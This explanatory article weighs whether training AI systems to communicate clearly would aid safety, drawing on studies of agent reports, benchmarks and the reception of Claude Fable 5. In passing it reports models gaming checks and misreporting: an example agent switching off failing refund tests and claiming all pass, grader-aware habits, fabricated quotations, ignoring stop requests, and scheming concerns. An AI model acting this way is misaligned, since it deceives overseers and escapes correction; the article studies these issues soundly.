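# Reasons not to invest in AI communication skill as a safety measure

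## The proposal to make AI systems better communicators

In AI safety, *articulacy* is an AI model's ability to say what it means precisely and in a form its human reader can follow. Large language models are programs that learn to predict text and that companies then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. People increasingly use them as agents, which take an instruction, work through dozens of steps of searching, running code and editing files, and then write a message about what they did. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) notes that this message is often all the person reads. The study set eight current models to work on four scripted research and business projects. By its measure, the person who asked for the work could not have understood or used 54% of the 480 replies.

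Some people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, see reason to invest money and research time in making models better communicators, because nobody can supervise work they cannot understand. Others doubt that the investment would make AI much safer, or fear that it would make some dangers worse.

### Articulacy, truthfulness and persuasiveness

The dispute depends on distinguishing articulacy from two related properties. *Truthfulness* is a model's tendency to report accurately what it has found and done, without overclaiming or leaving out problems. *Persuasiveness* is how strongly a text moves readers towards believing its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true.

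Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up the program that sends its monthly invoices. The agent cuts the running time from forty minutes to twelve, but two of the sixty tests, both on refunds, now fail, and the agent switches those two off. It could still write the manager an articulate report: "The invoice program now takes twelve minutes and passes all sixty tests. I did not keep the test results." The manager can easily understand this report, but the claim about the tests is false, and without the test results a careful manager has little reason to believe it.

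The report could instead be entirely accurate but unclear: "Fast-path in, 40→12. 58/60; RF pair off per N3." The manager has never seen note N3 and has no way to know that RF stands for refunds, so they come away believing nothing in particular.

A report can also be persuasive without being clear or true: "Rigorous multi-stage validation confirms that the optimised invoicing pipeline is robust across its full operational surface and ready for production." A reader can't tell from this what the agent tested, and the program is not ready. But it sounds as if someone checked, so a manager in a hurry may well approve the report.

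The manager needs a report like this: "The program now takes twelve minutes instead of forty. Two of the sixty tests fail, both on refunds, and I have switched them off. Do not send invoices until someone fixes these failures." Supporters of investing in communication skill hope for such reports. Critics ask whether training for clarity would produce them or just make the false ones better written.

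### The articulacy post

The argument for investing comes from *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. A commenter calls its author Dylan. Dylan attributes any failure of communication between an agent and its operator to a lack of articulacy, a lack of truthfulness, or both. Truthfulness covers whether the model reports what it sees without overclaiming, whether it gathers more information when an accurate answer requires it, and whether it misreports to achieve some other goal. Dylan then sets truthfulness aside as a separate problem. Dylan leaves persuasiveness out of this division and discusses it only later, as a danger.

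The complaints about unclear writing come from Dylan's own sessions with coding agents. Agents made up names such as "3-submission backtest budget" and "deception-affordance example", and Dylan had to ask what they meant. Agents also tend to call one document "the report" in one line and "the deliverable" in the next. They write too much, yet use shorthand where a technical reader needs the full term. Dylan suspects that much of this happens because agents write as though the reader had followed every step of the work.

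Most of Dylan's guesses about why a model that learned from human writing would do that concern *post-training*, which comes after a model has learned to predict text and shapes how it behaves and writes. One long-standing form, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. Since people cannot rate millions of answers, developers usually train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its predictions to score answers. A newer form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, scores a model with an automatic check, such as whether its code passes the tests.

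Dylan argues that in either form, the reward can miss what the developers wanted. The judge is often another language model that reads everything the agent did, so the agent loses no reward for leaving out of its report an explanation the judge has already seen elsewhere. After millions of such rounds, the agent's prose suits a reader who has seen everything. Agents also get most of their practice writing to other agents, to automatic graders, and to later stages of themselves that pick up from a summary when the record of the work grows too long, and they get little practice writing to humans. A further guess, unrelated to training, is that a model cannot detect how closely its operator is following a session, so it cannot determine how much to repeat.

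Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, offer a related explanation and an experiment. People stop using forms of language that are too hard to understand. Training for mathematics and code instead rewards the right answer, and it may favour packing more into fewer words because models can handle only a limited amount of text at once. In the experiment, they trained a small open model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences, with a penalty on length. Most of the sentences had a longer and a shorter correct form, for instance with or without an optional "that", and people choose between such forms according to context. Any length penalty made the model use the short form nearly every time, unless a second penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. The preference carried over to other phrases with an optional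 "that" which were not in its training data, but to only one of four unrelated constructions.

Clark and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, which seems right because outsiders cannot rerun a leading model's post-training. Compression would account for the coined labels and the missing explanations, but not for Dylan's complaint that models go on too long. Clark and colleagues also note earlier work in which human-feedback training rewarded longer answers.

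There is better evidence that agents carry their private working language into their reports. Jiang and colleagues traced the labels that agents had coined and left unexplained, and found that 53% had first appeared in the agent's own files, its instructions to its tools, or its notes from an earlier session. They also told the model that the user had seen only their own messages and the agent's earlier replies. The share of unusable replies went from 52% to 50%, a change too small to distinguish from chance, which suggests that ignorance of what the reader has seen is not the whole problem.

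Dylan argues that a simpler cause underlies all of these. Good writing is hard to specify and harder to verify, and developers struggle to improve what they cannot measure. Dylan adds that AI companies have too little commercial incentive to prioritize making models articulate, and that nobody has yet seen the harm that could come from models whose abilities far exceed their capacity to explain themselves.

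### A public evaluation as the remedy

Dylan wants a high-quality public evaluation, meaning a set of tasks with a scoring method, that developers can train against until the scores rise. An independent body should build it, because people would suspect a company that published its own test of grading its models by the same style rules it had trained them on. A public test would also make companies compete visibly and give the firms that sell training data an example to copy. As a first attempt, Dylan suggests adding rubrics (written scoring rules) for effective communication to existing tests of technical summarising. Skilled human writers might later draw up a fuller set of principles.

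Jiang and colleagues built a measure close to what Dylan asks for. A language model, the "reader", takes the place of the person who requested the work and sees only what that person has seen. It lists the questions the person would need answered to understand the reply, then looks for the answers, and it must quote the passage that contains each one. A reply fails if any question has no answer, if the reply is in the wrong language, or if no sentence in it responds to the request. The reader's verdict matched the majority of five human annotators on 82% of 300 replies. A second model scores accuracy separately by comparing the reply with the full record of the agent's work.

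*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) contains a different design, for the chains of reasoning that models write out on the way to an answer. One part of the score is whether a weaker model can take over a half-finished chain and continue it successfully. Other parts cover length, backtracking and repetition. Repetition has a simple formula: for each step $s_i$ in the chain, take its greatest similarity in meaning to any earlier step,

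$$\text{Redundancy}(s_i) = \max_{j<i}\ \mathrm{sim}(s_i, s_j).$$

A commenter on *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target* warns against using weak models as stand-ins for people, arguing that they misunderstand text differently from people who lack the context. Figures from Jiang and colleagues give this warning some support, even for a reader model that works fairly well. The human majority still failed 26% of the replies in which the model found nothing missing. Another commenter wonders whether a judge that sees only a random fragment of the text would teach models to write passages that make sense on their own.

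Asking people which text they prefer has a weakness too, because they may choose the less complete one. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) compares two systems that search for sources and write reports from them. Human assessors favoured one system on 13 of 17 topics, although its reports covered fewer of the points that a good answer had to contain. Its reports were also shorter, and a standard readability formula rated them much easier to read, with a school grade level of 15.7 against 22.2. The systems differed in other ways, so readability may not explain the preference. Still, training a model on those votes would have rewarded the less complete reports.

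### Three claims about safety

Dylan claims that superhuman articulacy, meaning the ability to explain things better than any person could, would help with safety in three ways.

The broadest argument concerns *scalable oversight*, methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. As systems grow more capable, their actions and motives become harder to understand, so people will need other AI systems to examine and report on that behaviour. As long as a person keeps a say in the outcome, somebody has to explain the findings in words that person understands, and more intricate behaviour requires a better explainer. So on Dylan's account, AI systems must keep getting better at explaining as they become more capable.

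*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan at the research organisation Transluce to train an AI assistant to answer people's questions about another model, such as whether it has an objective that it would not admit to if asked. Steinhardt wants the assistant to turn the question into something testable, produce data that meets the test, and do both in a way that people have good reason to trust. Training would begin with a large body of experiments on the model under study, move on to oversight tasks with verified answers, and end with practice in answering questions in ordinary language. Communication skill matters mainly in that last stage, though an assistant that failed there would be of little use to the person asking.

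Dylan also expects articulacy to delay *handoff*, the point at which people stop checking a kind of work and leave it to AI systems. On this view, handoff comes when human checking becomes the bottleneck. Suppose an agent makes forty changes to a program each day and its one reviewer needs fifteen minutes to understand each. The reviewer can cover thirty-two in an eight-hour day, so the queue grows and the company has a reason to stop reviewing. If clearer explanations cut the time to ten minutes, the reviewer can cover forty-eight and keep up until the agent's output exceeds that number. Articulacy therefore only delays handoff, and only to the extent that reviewers spend their time working out what the agent meant rather than checking whether it was right.

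The last claim is that better writing would make dishonesty easier to detect. At present, a misleading report can readily be explained by the model's bad writing. If models became superb writers, that explanation would be much less plausible, and a misleading report would be stronger evidence that the model was not being truthful. It would not be proof, and how much stronger the evidence becomes depends on how common bad writing and untruthfulness were to begin with. This claim requires more writing skill than the other two, because bad writing remains a possible explanation as long as a model still writes badly now and then.

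### The objections

Dylan ends with four reasons not to invest, none longer than two sentences.

One reason not to invest in making AI systems better communicators is that it may be a step towards superhuman persuasion. A writer who explains well knows what the reader already believes, which examples will work and what to leave out. Persuasion requires the same knowledge, so training AI systems to explain well may also make them more persuasive. A commenter raises the related concern that a clear falsehood can score as well as a clear truth on a rubric for clarity.

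Articulate models would also spread faster through the economy, because people can hand more work to a system whose reports they can read. Dylan concedes that one could argue this would shorten timelines, the word AI researchers use for the years remaining until AI becomes extremely powerful, and so leave less time for safety research. A commenter argues more generally that although alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, requires capable models, it doesn't follow that every gain in capability serves alignment. The commenter accepts that some safety work will unavoidably advance capabilities and would not stop it for that reason, but argues that a step that would advance alignment in isolation may be a bad choice when other actors are involved.

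Researchers have a similar dispute about conceptual reasoning, roughly the kind that philosophy calls for, where nobody can run an experiment or write a proof. Some want to speed up AI systems' progress in it. williawa (2026) replies in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* that weakness at such reasoning is a large part of what makes current systems safe. williawa argues that today's models are already somewhat misaligned, and that this weakness helps keep them from scheming, that is, from working covertly against the people in charge of them. A similar argument about communication would be that a model that explains itself badly is probably also bad at making up a convincing cover story.

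AI systems' poor writing may be temporary, because smarter models may write better. Clark and colleagues compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Opus 5 and its successor Opus 5.5, on features that make sentences hard to process. The newer model scored lower in 19 of 21 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in eight. If that trend continues, money spent now on making models articulate would pay for an improvement that was coming anyway. If models write badly because they lack ability, the problem should pass as they become more capable. But if the cause is training in which they never write for a human reader, a more capable model trained the same way could still write badly, and Anthropic or any other company would have to change the training deliberately.

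Finally, Dylan doubts whether AI systems can become superhumanly articulate, but thinks the skill is worth working on regardless. The post doesn't explain this doubt, but two reasons are plausible. Some material may be too hard to get across to a busy person in ten minutes, however it is worded. Graders may also fail to recognise explanations that are better than the best human ones, which would leave developers without a training signal.

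Dylan's list omits two objections. The first is that the gains may be small compared with those from other safety work. Bad prose is only one reason a supervisor may misjudge a model's work. The supervisor may also have too many reports to read, lack the evidence to check any of them, or be dealing with a model that conceals what it did. Part of the gain may also take little effort to achieve. When Jiang and colleagues added a single message spelling out what the reply had to contain, the share of unusable replies fell from 52% to 43%, and errors and omissions fell from 1.41 to 1.07 per reply. Having a second model rewrite the reply brought the unusable share down to 36%. One of Dylan's commenters gets much better results just by asking the model to look up a writing guide for the genre first. A critic can argue that these simple fixes leave little for a large programme to do, though a supporter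 can answer that more than a third of replies were still unusable even after the second model's rewrite.

The other missing objection is that work on articulacy would draw effort away from oversight and truthfulness. People who can design a good test of clarity could probably design a good test of overclaiming, and either test could use the same human raters and computing power. Investing in articulacy therefore means giving up what those people, that money and that computing power would have achieved in their next best use. The objection is stronger if truthfulness is a separate problem, as Dylan's division implies, because work on articulacy alone would then not improve it.

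### What "investing" could mean

The strength of each objection depends on the size of the investment, and people who argue about articulacy do not always have the same size in mind. The smallest investment is to measure the problem and write a better instruction. Jiang and colleagues needed scripted projects, an existing model to act as reader, and five annotators for the main set of human labels. A project of that size takes few resources from other safety work and does not train a model, so the concerns about persuasion and faster spread barely apply. Little would be lost if the problem was about to disappear anyway.

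The public evaluation that Dylan proposes would also be cheap to build compared with training a model. Its effects could be large despite the low cost, because it is meant to make companies compete on it and data firms produce suitable training material. If it succeeds, it will change how widely used models write, without rewarding any quality it fails to measure, including truthfulness. The persuasion and diffusion objections therefore apply to a successful benchmark nearly as much as to a training programme. The objection about diverted effort applies less at the start and more once companies assign staff to raising their scores.

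A company could go further and make clarity a standing part of post-training, with paid human readers who have not seen the agent's work. This would compete with other projects for raters, engineers and computing power, and a critic can fairly ask what else they would have done. The concern is greater for a charitable funder with a fixed safety budget, which might be paying for something the market would soon have supplied. Customers want readable reports, so companies have some commercial reason to fund the work themselves, even if Dylan is right that the reason is weak today.

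The most ambitious version of the proposal is a research programme to build models that explain things better than any human can. The doubt about scaling could be a decisive objection to such a programme, though it hardly matters to someone who wants legible bug reports. The persuasion objection is also most serious here, because readers have never had to judge a writer of that skill.

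## Claude Fable 5's hard-to-read reports and their repair in 2026

The objection that AI systems' poor writing is temporary has two versions. In one, models should become easier to read as they become more capable. In the other, developers fix bad writing once enough customers complain, because customers pay for work they can read. Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, is a partial test of the objection. It was more capable than Anthropic's earlier public models but harder to read, and Anthropic released two successors before the end of the year.

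### A more capable model that was harder to read

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it reported top results on nearly every benchmark it had run. The model's lead over Anthropic's other models grew as tasks became longer and more complex. Anthropic also gave a small group of vetted organisations the same model with fewer safeguards, called Claude Mythos 5, so testers' findings about one model's writing should largely apply to the other's.

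Complaints about Claude's writing spread within weeks. On 6 July a Reddit user objected to "the most dense sentences and made-up compound words", and to undefined concepts that Claude invented and then built into plans. The post drew more than 700 upvotes and 376 comments, according to mcp.directory's *Stop Claude from inventing jargon*. People began calling the style "Claudish".

One user of Fable 5 collected examples of its hard-to-read sentences, including "The prompt will lag the disk, the disk will not lie to you." This means that the model's instructions may be out of date, so the files on the computer are a better guide. Another was "The run day speaks first", which means roughly "When there are other things to do, run this task first."

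A user of Claude's coding agent complained about a different kind of sentence: "Cap the study-lifecycle handlers so a hung study can't wedge the deep-link". It probably meant that the program should limit how long it spends opening and closing a study, so that a frozen study can't block a link to a page inside the app. A manager who had to approve the change would also have to guess what the sentence meant.

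In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes Claudish as compact technical vocabulary used in very concise statements about complicated relationships. His examples include "gated on", meaning that one thing cannot happen until another has, and "load-bearing", meaning that other things depend on it. Many of these words come from existing technical fields, but Claude draws on more fields than any one reader is likely to know. Deng built a translator with a dictionary of common expressions, and it has had over a million views on the social network X.

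Deng also noticed that people who spend hours a day with coding agents learn to understand the style at once and start using it themselves. A critic of investing in AI communication skill could count this as another way the problem solves itself, but it does so only for people who read agents' reports all day. An auditor or government inspector who reads one report a month will not pick up the vocabulary, and oversight may depend on such occasional readers.

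### What Anthropic acknowledged

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, which presents the company's tests of the model's abilities and risks, reported that early users had complained of "dense, difficult-to-follow writing in places, and less voluntary explanation of ongoing work". The company added that none of the early feedback was entirely new and that some of it did not match its own measurements. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model from April 2026, also wrote densely and described itself as having "a compression habit", according to *Overview*, a summary of that model's system card.

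Anthropic also found that the new model's written reasoning before it answers was denser than that of earlier models, and on rare occasions almost completely illegible. The worst cases came from a card puzzle used in training. Near the end of training, the model would begin a solution in ordinary language and drift into passages such as "2♣-celled-+-9♥-celled-simultaneously-UNAVOIDABLE", which seems to mean that the two of clubs and the nine of hearts must occupy spare spaces at the same time. The model typically returned to a more normal style shortly before it replied to a person. Some working language still reaches readers. Jiang and colleagues found this when they traced agents' unexplained labels back to the agents' own files and notes.

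The same system card has evidence about how training shapes the way a model presents its work. Anthropic studied a somewhat different version of the model for signs that it was internally registering a grader, the program that would score its work. These signs were most common in coding exercises where another model did some of the grading and was at high risk of being fooled. When researchers weakened the internal pattern associated with being graded, the model less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, and declared that it had followed the user's instructions. Its reward also fell, which suggests that the grader had been rewarding these habits.

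Anthropic considers the effects mostly superficial, and the density that users complained about is not one of the three habits. Still, the experiment supports the articulacy post's suspicion that models learn to write for automatic judges rather than for human readers. It also counts against waiting for smarter models, since signs of grader awareness became more common during training.

Anthropic told customers how to work around the unclear writing. *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, its guide to writing instructions for the model, warns that long jobs can end in text full of arrows, shorthand, technical detail and "references to thinking the user never saw". The guide includes a passage for customers to add to their instructions, which tells the model that its reader has seen none of the work. The final report should open with the outcome, use complete sentences, drop any labels the model made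 up along the way, and explain in plain language each file or setting it mentions. The model should choose clarity over brevity if it can't have both. A separate instruction tells it to save space by leaving out details that would not change what the reader does next, rather than by squeezing sentences into fragments.

To keep reports truthful, the guide also instructs the model to check each claim about its progress against the result of something it did in that session, and to say so if a test failed or it skipped a step. Anthropic reports that this nearly eliminated fabricated progress reports in its testing, even on tasks designed to provoke them. It claims only that the clarity passage "mitigates" the problem, which fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that a similar instruction helped only in part. Anthropic evidently treats unclear reports and false reports as separate faults, since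 it gives customers a different remedy for each.

### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, twelve weeks after Fable 5, and marketed it partly on clearer communication. According to *Vibe Check*, Parrott and Shipper's (2026) review for the technology publication Every, the company promised less stock phrasing, shorter updates and closer attention to instructions about writing. Anthropic also published praise from customers. SVA Consulting's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* relays that the trading firm Jane Street found the model easier to follow as assignments became more complicated, and that the software company Red Hat noticed more concise updates. Because Anthropic chose these testimonials itself, they are weak evidence about the model but good evidence that the company expected clearer communication to sell.

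Every's staff tested Fable 5.1 for about a week on coding, writing and office work. They had found Fable 5 powerful but slow and hard to understand. Shipper's first message to the team about the new model was "I can actually understand what it's saying." In the outputs they measured, Fable 5.1 wrote at a lower school grade level, an estimate of the schooling needed to read a text, than Anthropic's Opus 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used fewer of the phrases that give away machine writing. That comparison did not include Fable 5, so the evidence that Fable 5.1 improved on it is the testers' impression.

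Parrott and Shipper also found that the model did more than they asked. A request for 1,000 words produced 1,288, a request for three to six themes produced eight, and a request for eight to twelve quotations produced 43. Five of 27 quotations were not in the source. At the highest effort setting, the model launched agents it did not need and kept going when Shipper asked it to stop and explain. There is no matching count of quotations for Fable 5, so these results do not show that accuracy fell as the prose improved. But the more readable model still made up quotations, which a reader could discover only by checking the source.

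The grade-level result also needs some care. The best-known formula of this kind, Flesch–Kincaid, uses only the length of sentences and words:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

"The run day speaks first" has five words of one syllable each, which gives a grade of −1.8, easier than any school text. The translation "When there are other things to do, run this task first" scores 1.6, so the formula rates the obscure sentence as easier. Such formulas are meant for longer passages, but a longer passage full of short, undefined labels would also get a misleadingly easy score. For this question, Shipper's remark about understanding the model is arguably better evidence than the grade level.

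Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports mixed results from its honesty tests. The model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has finished a task or to make up material it never received, but it is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When the business deploying it tells it to assert something it knows to be false, it complies more often if it judges the harm to be low.

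Complaints about style continued after the release of Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* still advises customers who find that the prose "runs long and dense", and those whose summaries copy a source's words without quotation marks. The tutorial *Write better with Claude Fable 5.1* describes overloaded paragraphs and figurative phrases in place of literal statements, much like the examples from Fable 5. Fable 5.1 also writes fewer updates during long jobs than Fable 5 did, so a user may see nothing for minutes and then receive a final message that covers only the last step.

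Fable 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes a section headed "Make reports easy to follow", for customers whose users read final reports after long tasks. Two releases after Fable 5, Anthropic still thought its customers needed this advice. The advice doesn't show how common the problem still was, and it may have become much rarer by then.

### Greater capability or customer demand

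Users reported that Fable 5 was harder to read than the weaker models before it, which counts against the view that capability by itself improves writing. Defenders of this view can fairly reply that Fable 5.1 was both more capable and clearer than Fable 5, and that Clark and colleagues found a similar improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. But this reply reduces the claim to a loose long-run tendency, under which a whole generation of models can become more capable and less readable.

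A better defence is that Fable 5 could write clearly all along but did not do so by default. A pasted instruction helped, which supports this. If so, the model lacked training or instructions to use this skill, and more capability would not supply either.

Customer demand explains the order of events better. Users complained, Anthropic published a workaround, and within three months it was promoting a model for its clearer communication. Changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model in its own apps, also suggest deliberate repair. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares a leaked copy of the new prompt with the previous one. The old prompt included a rule against bullet points in reports and explanations, which was meant to improve the writing. Breunig thinks this rule is partly why Fable 5 and Opus 5 packed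 short, curt points into dense paragraphs that read like bulleted lists without the bullets. The new prompt relaxed the rule.

Breunig also tracked such instructions through four versions of Opus. Anthropic removed some for good, apparently because training had fixed the habit, but had to restore others, including warnings against overusing "honestly" and "straightforward". Gains made this way need upkeep, and a developer with other priorities could let them lapse.

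The evidence that demand drove the repair is circumstantial. Outsiders cannot see what Anthropic changed in training or how much it spent on improving the writing, and a general improvement in its methods could have made the prose clearer as a side effect. Either way, no charitable funder had to pay for the repair, which weakens the case for spending safety money on making coding agents' reports more readable.

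Customer demand is less effective at getting faults fixed when customers cannot see them. Customers notice dense prose on the first reading but notice an invented quotation only if they check it. They never see the model's full reasoning, because Anthropic gives them only a summary, so the raw text could become illegible without any customer complaining. Safety researchers read that text to find out why a model acted as it did.

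A developer may also accept worse legibility in exchange for something else. Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos Preview access to internal discussions and asked it to review a draft of the alignment assessment in the June system card. The review listed the legibility of the assessed model's reasoning among the regressions. It described some regressions, without identifying them, as ones Anthropic had expected because they were likely to result from decisions to improve the model in other ways.

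A supporter of investment could therefore stop arguing for better customer reports and ask for money to keep reasoning readable for safety staff. A critic might well agree to that, but would call it monitoring work, which has little need for a model that explains things very well.

### OpenAI's models

The evidence on OpenAI's models is thinner. Parrott reports in Every's newsletter that GPT-5.6 Sol came last of six models on Every's writing benchmark. Sol also scored 56 out of 100 on Every's test of senior engineering work, against 90 for Fable, so these results are no evidence that the more capable model writes worse. Parrott still used Sol to work through 24 drafts of the article about it. Every's staff like Sol because it is fast, good at finding and using relevant material, and easy to redirect. Customers can evidently tolerate weak prose from a model that suits them in other ways, which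 reduces the pressure on a developer to improve the model's writing.

*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing firm Graphite, measured stylistic habits across successive versions of several companies' models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses em dashes, the best-known sign of AI writing, 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, and it uses the well-known signs overall 29% less often than human writers. But it explains what things are *not* twelve times as often as human writers do. Claude makes comparisons of the form "less X, more Y" 82 times as often as human writers, and its score for mannered prose has risen 19% since Opus 4.

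OpenAI's results are what one would expect if developers mostly fix the habits that people complain about. A widely recognised habit almost disappeared, while a less famous one remained far above the human rate. None of these figures measures whether a reader can understand a report, since a text without em dashes can still leave out the test results.

### A test of whether capability brings clearer writing

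A few releases from one company cannot settle whether greater capability makes models more articulate. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) devised a more systematic test to find out how far high scores on safety benchmarks reflect safety in particular and how far they reflect general capability.

The first step is to reduce many capability benchmarks to a single score. Take a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark, covering such things as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Rescale every column to have an average of zero and the same spread, so that no benchmark counts for more just because its scores vary more. Then find the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most, which statisticians call the first principal component. If $z_{ij}$ is the rescaled score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that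 benchmark, the capability score is

$$c_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij}.$$

One number can stand in for many benchmarks because models that do well on one tend to do well on the others.

The second step is to rank the models by capability score, rank them again by the safety benchmark, and compare the two orders. With $n$ models and no ties, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

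where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. A value of 1 means that the orders are identical, 0 that they have no overall relation, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. Ren, Basart and colleagues found high correlations for many popular safety benchmarks. One was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Scores on such a benchmark rise as models become more capable in general, so a company could present ordinary progress as progress on safety, which is the practice that the title refers to.

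The table below applies the test to two possible articulacy benchmarks, using invented numbers. Each benchmark measures the percentage of a model's reports that a reader new to the work could understand and use.

| Model | Capability score | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −1.5 | 31 | 48 |
| 2 | −0.9 | 38 | 61 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 45 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 52 | 57 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 50 | 44 |
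| 6 | 1.3 | 63 | 52 |
| **Correlation with capability** | | **0.94** | **−0.09** |

On benchmark A, only models 4 and 5 are out of order. If real results looked like this, a funder could expect models to write better with each generation and would have little reason to pay for that improvement. On benchmark B, the most capable model comes third and the second-best writer is a middling model, so waiting for capability to rise would achieve nothing, and somebody would have to work on the writing directly.

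A low correlation between capability and articulacy would not show that safety funders have to pay for improving articulacy. Fable 5's dense prose would lower the correlation, yet Anthropic repaired the prose. A low correlation can also mean that a benchmark measures mostly noise, so somebody would first have to compare its scores with human readers' judgements. A high correlation would not show that one causes the other, because the companies with the most capable models may also have the most customers to please and the most money to spend on pleasing them. This hardly matters to the funder, since articulacy would improve either way, unless demand later shifted to something else.

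Some of the same researchers later asked a similar question about honesty in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). They compared what models assert when they have a reason to lie with what the same models state without that pressure. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. A critic of investing in communication skill can cite this result, because it suggests that honesty needs more deliberate work than knowledge does.

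Nobody appears to have published the equivalent result for communication skill. The eight models that Jiang and colleagues tested would be a small sample, because a rank correlation across eight models has to exceed about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A convincing test would need a few dozen models from several companies, all writing reports on the same tasks for readers who had not seen the work.

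## An experiment on how well models pass on what they know

A model can solve a problem without helping the person it is working with understand it. Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain*, using KITE, a user study with 118 people. The study comes closer than most to testing whether communication skill rises with capability, but it covers conversations about a problem rather than reports on finished work.

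In the first phase of KITE, people and a language model discussed possible ways to solve a problem. In the second, people had to carry out the solution without the model. If a strong model had stayed available, it could have produced a good answer for someone who understood none of it. Without it, people could rely only on what they had taken from the conversation and what they already knew.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, has a notation for the difference. $Y$ is what a person produces with the model's help, $K_0$ is what they could do unaided beforehand, and $K_1$ is what they can do unaided afterwards. The gain in ability is

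$$\Delta K = K_1 - K_0,$$

and it need not move with $Y$. Fan cites a trial with about a thousand school pupils in which a GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without it by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss in the exam. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar illusion with logic puzzles, where people's scores while using AI overstated what they could then do alone. The second phase of KITE guards against this illusion, which matters for oversight too. A supervisor who can follow an argument only while the model is there to help is unlikely to notice where it goes wrong.

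In KITE, people generally did better after talking to models with higher benchmark scores, but the relationship was inconsistent and had significant outliers. Shi and colleagues conclude that passing on knowledge is a distinct capability, which developers would have to work on directly.

The outliers show that a strong model can be a poor explainer, but they less clearly show a need for dedicated work, because a user study cannot establish whether the weakness would persist in the next generation of models. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the tasks were short. KITE also did not test dishonest explanations, so it provides no evidence on whether a model that transfers knowledge well would be easier to catch in a lie.

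### Where the knowledge gets lost

Shi and colleagues found that behavioural and strategic factors influenced whether the transfer succeeded. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) examines such factors in a similar experiment. In it, 139 people playing Connect Four and 111 playing Othello solved one puzzle with an assistant and then related puzzles alone. The researchers gave the assistant the best next move every time, so differences in what people learned are unlikely to have come from differences in what it knew.

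People who thought aloud to the assistant tended to play better afterwards (a correlation of 0.36), and people who simply asked for the answer tended to play worse (−0.22). People also tended to play better later when the assistant explained the position (0.23) and worse when it supplied the next move (−0.24). These correlations are modest, and people who already reason well may be more likely to think aloud. Still, the assistant's explanations depended partly on what people asked for, and improving the model's writing would not entirely change that.

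A much larger medical study shows where information is lost. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,298 people in Britain what might be wrong with a patient in a written scenario and what the patient should do. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they liked, mostly internet search. When given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants, they named one in only 66% to 73% of cases. The participants themselves then named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

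The first drop happened largely because people told the model too little. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out information the model needed, and the person supplied more later in only seven of those. To fix this, a model would have to ask better questions, which is a communication skill but not quite articulacy. The second drop looks more like a failure of explanation. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 39%, so they evidently could not tell the good suggestions from the bad. Clearer reasons for each suggestion might have helped, but fewer wrong suggestions would have helped too.

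Command R+ was the weakest of the three models when it worked alone, but it mentioned a relevant condition in conversation slightly more often than the other two. The difference is too small to tell us much. There is stronger evidence for the broader result that scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well people did with a model. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

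*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with AI, even when the model was weaker than a typical person working alone. Skill at working with AI was only moderately related to skill at solving the problems. People who were better at inferring what others know and intend got better answers from the model, but people who were only good at the task did not. So the results of a study like KITE partly reflect how well its participants work with AI, and a company that wants better oversight could train its reviewers as well as its models.

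### Whether a more capable model explains better

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, come close to directly testing the objection that smarter models will explain well without special effort. Readers in their experiment had to judge whether a short social media post came from a person or from GPT-5.4. Language models are good at this task, but when three leading models wrote hints about what to look for, readers chose correctly only 51.3% of the time, barely better than chance.

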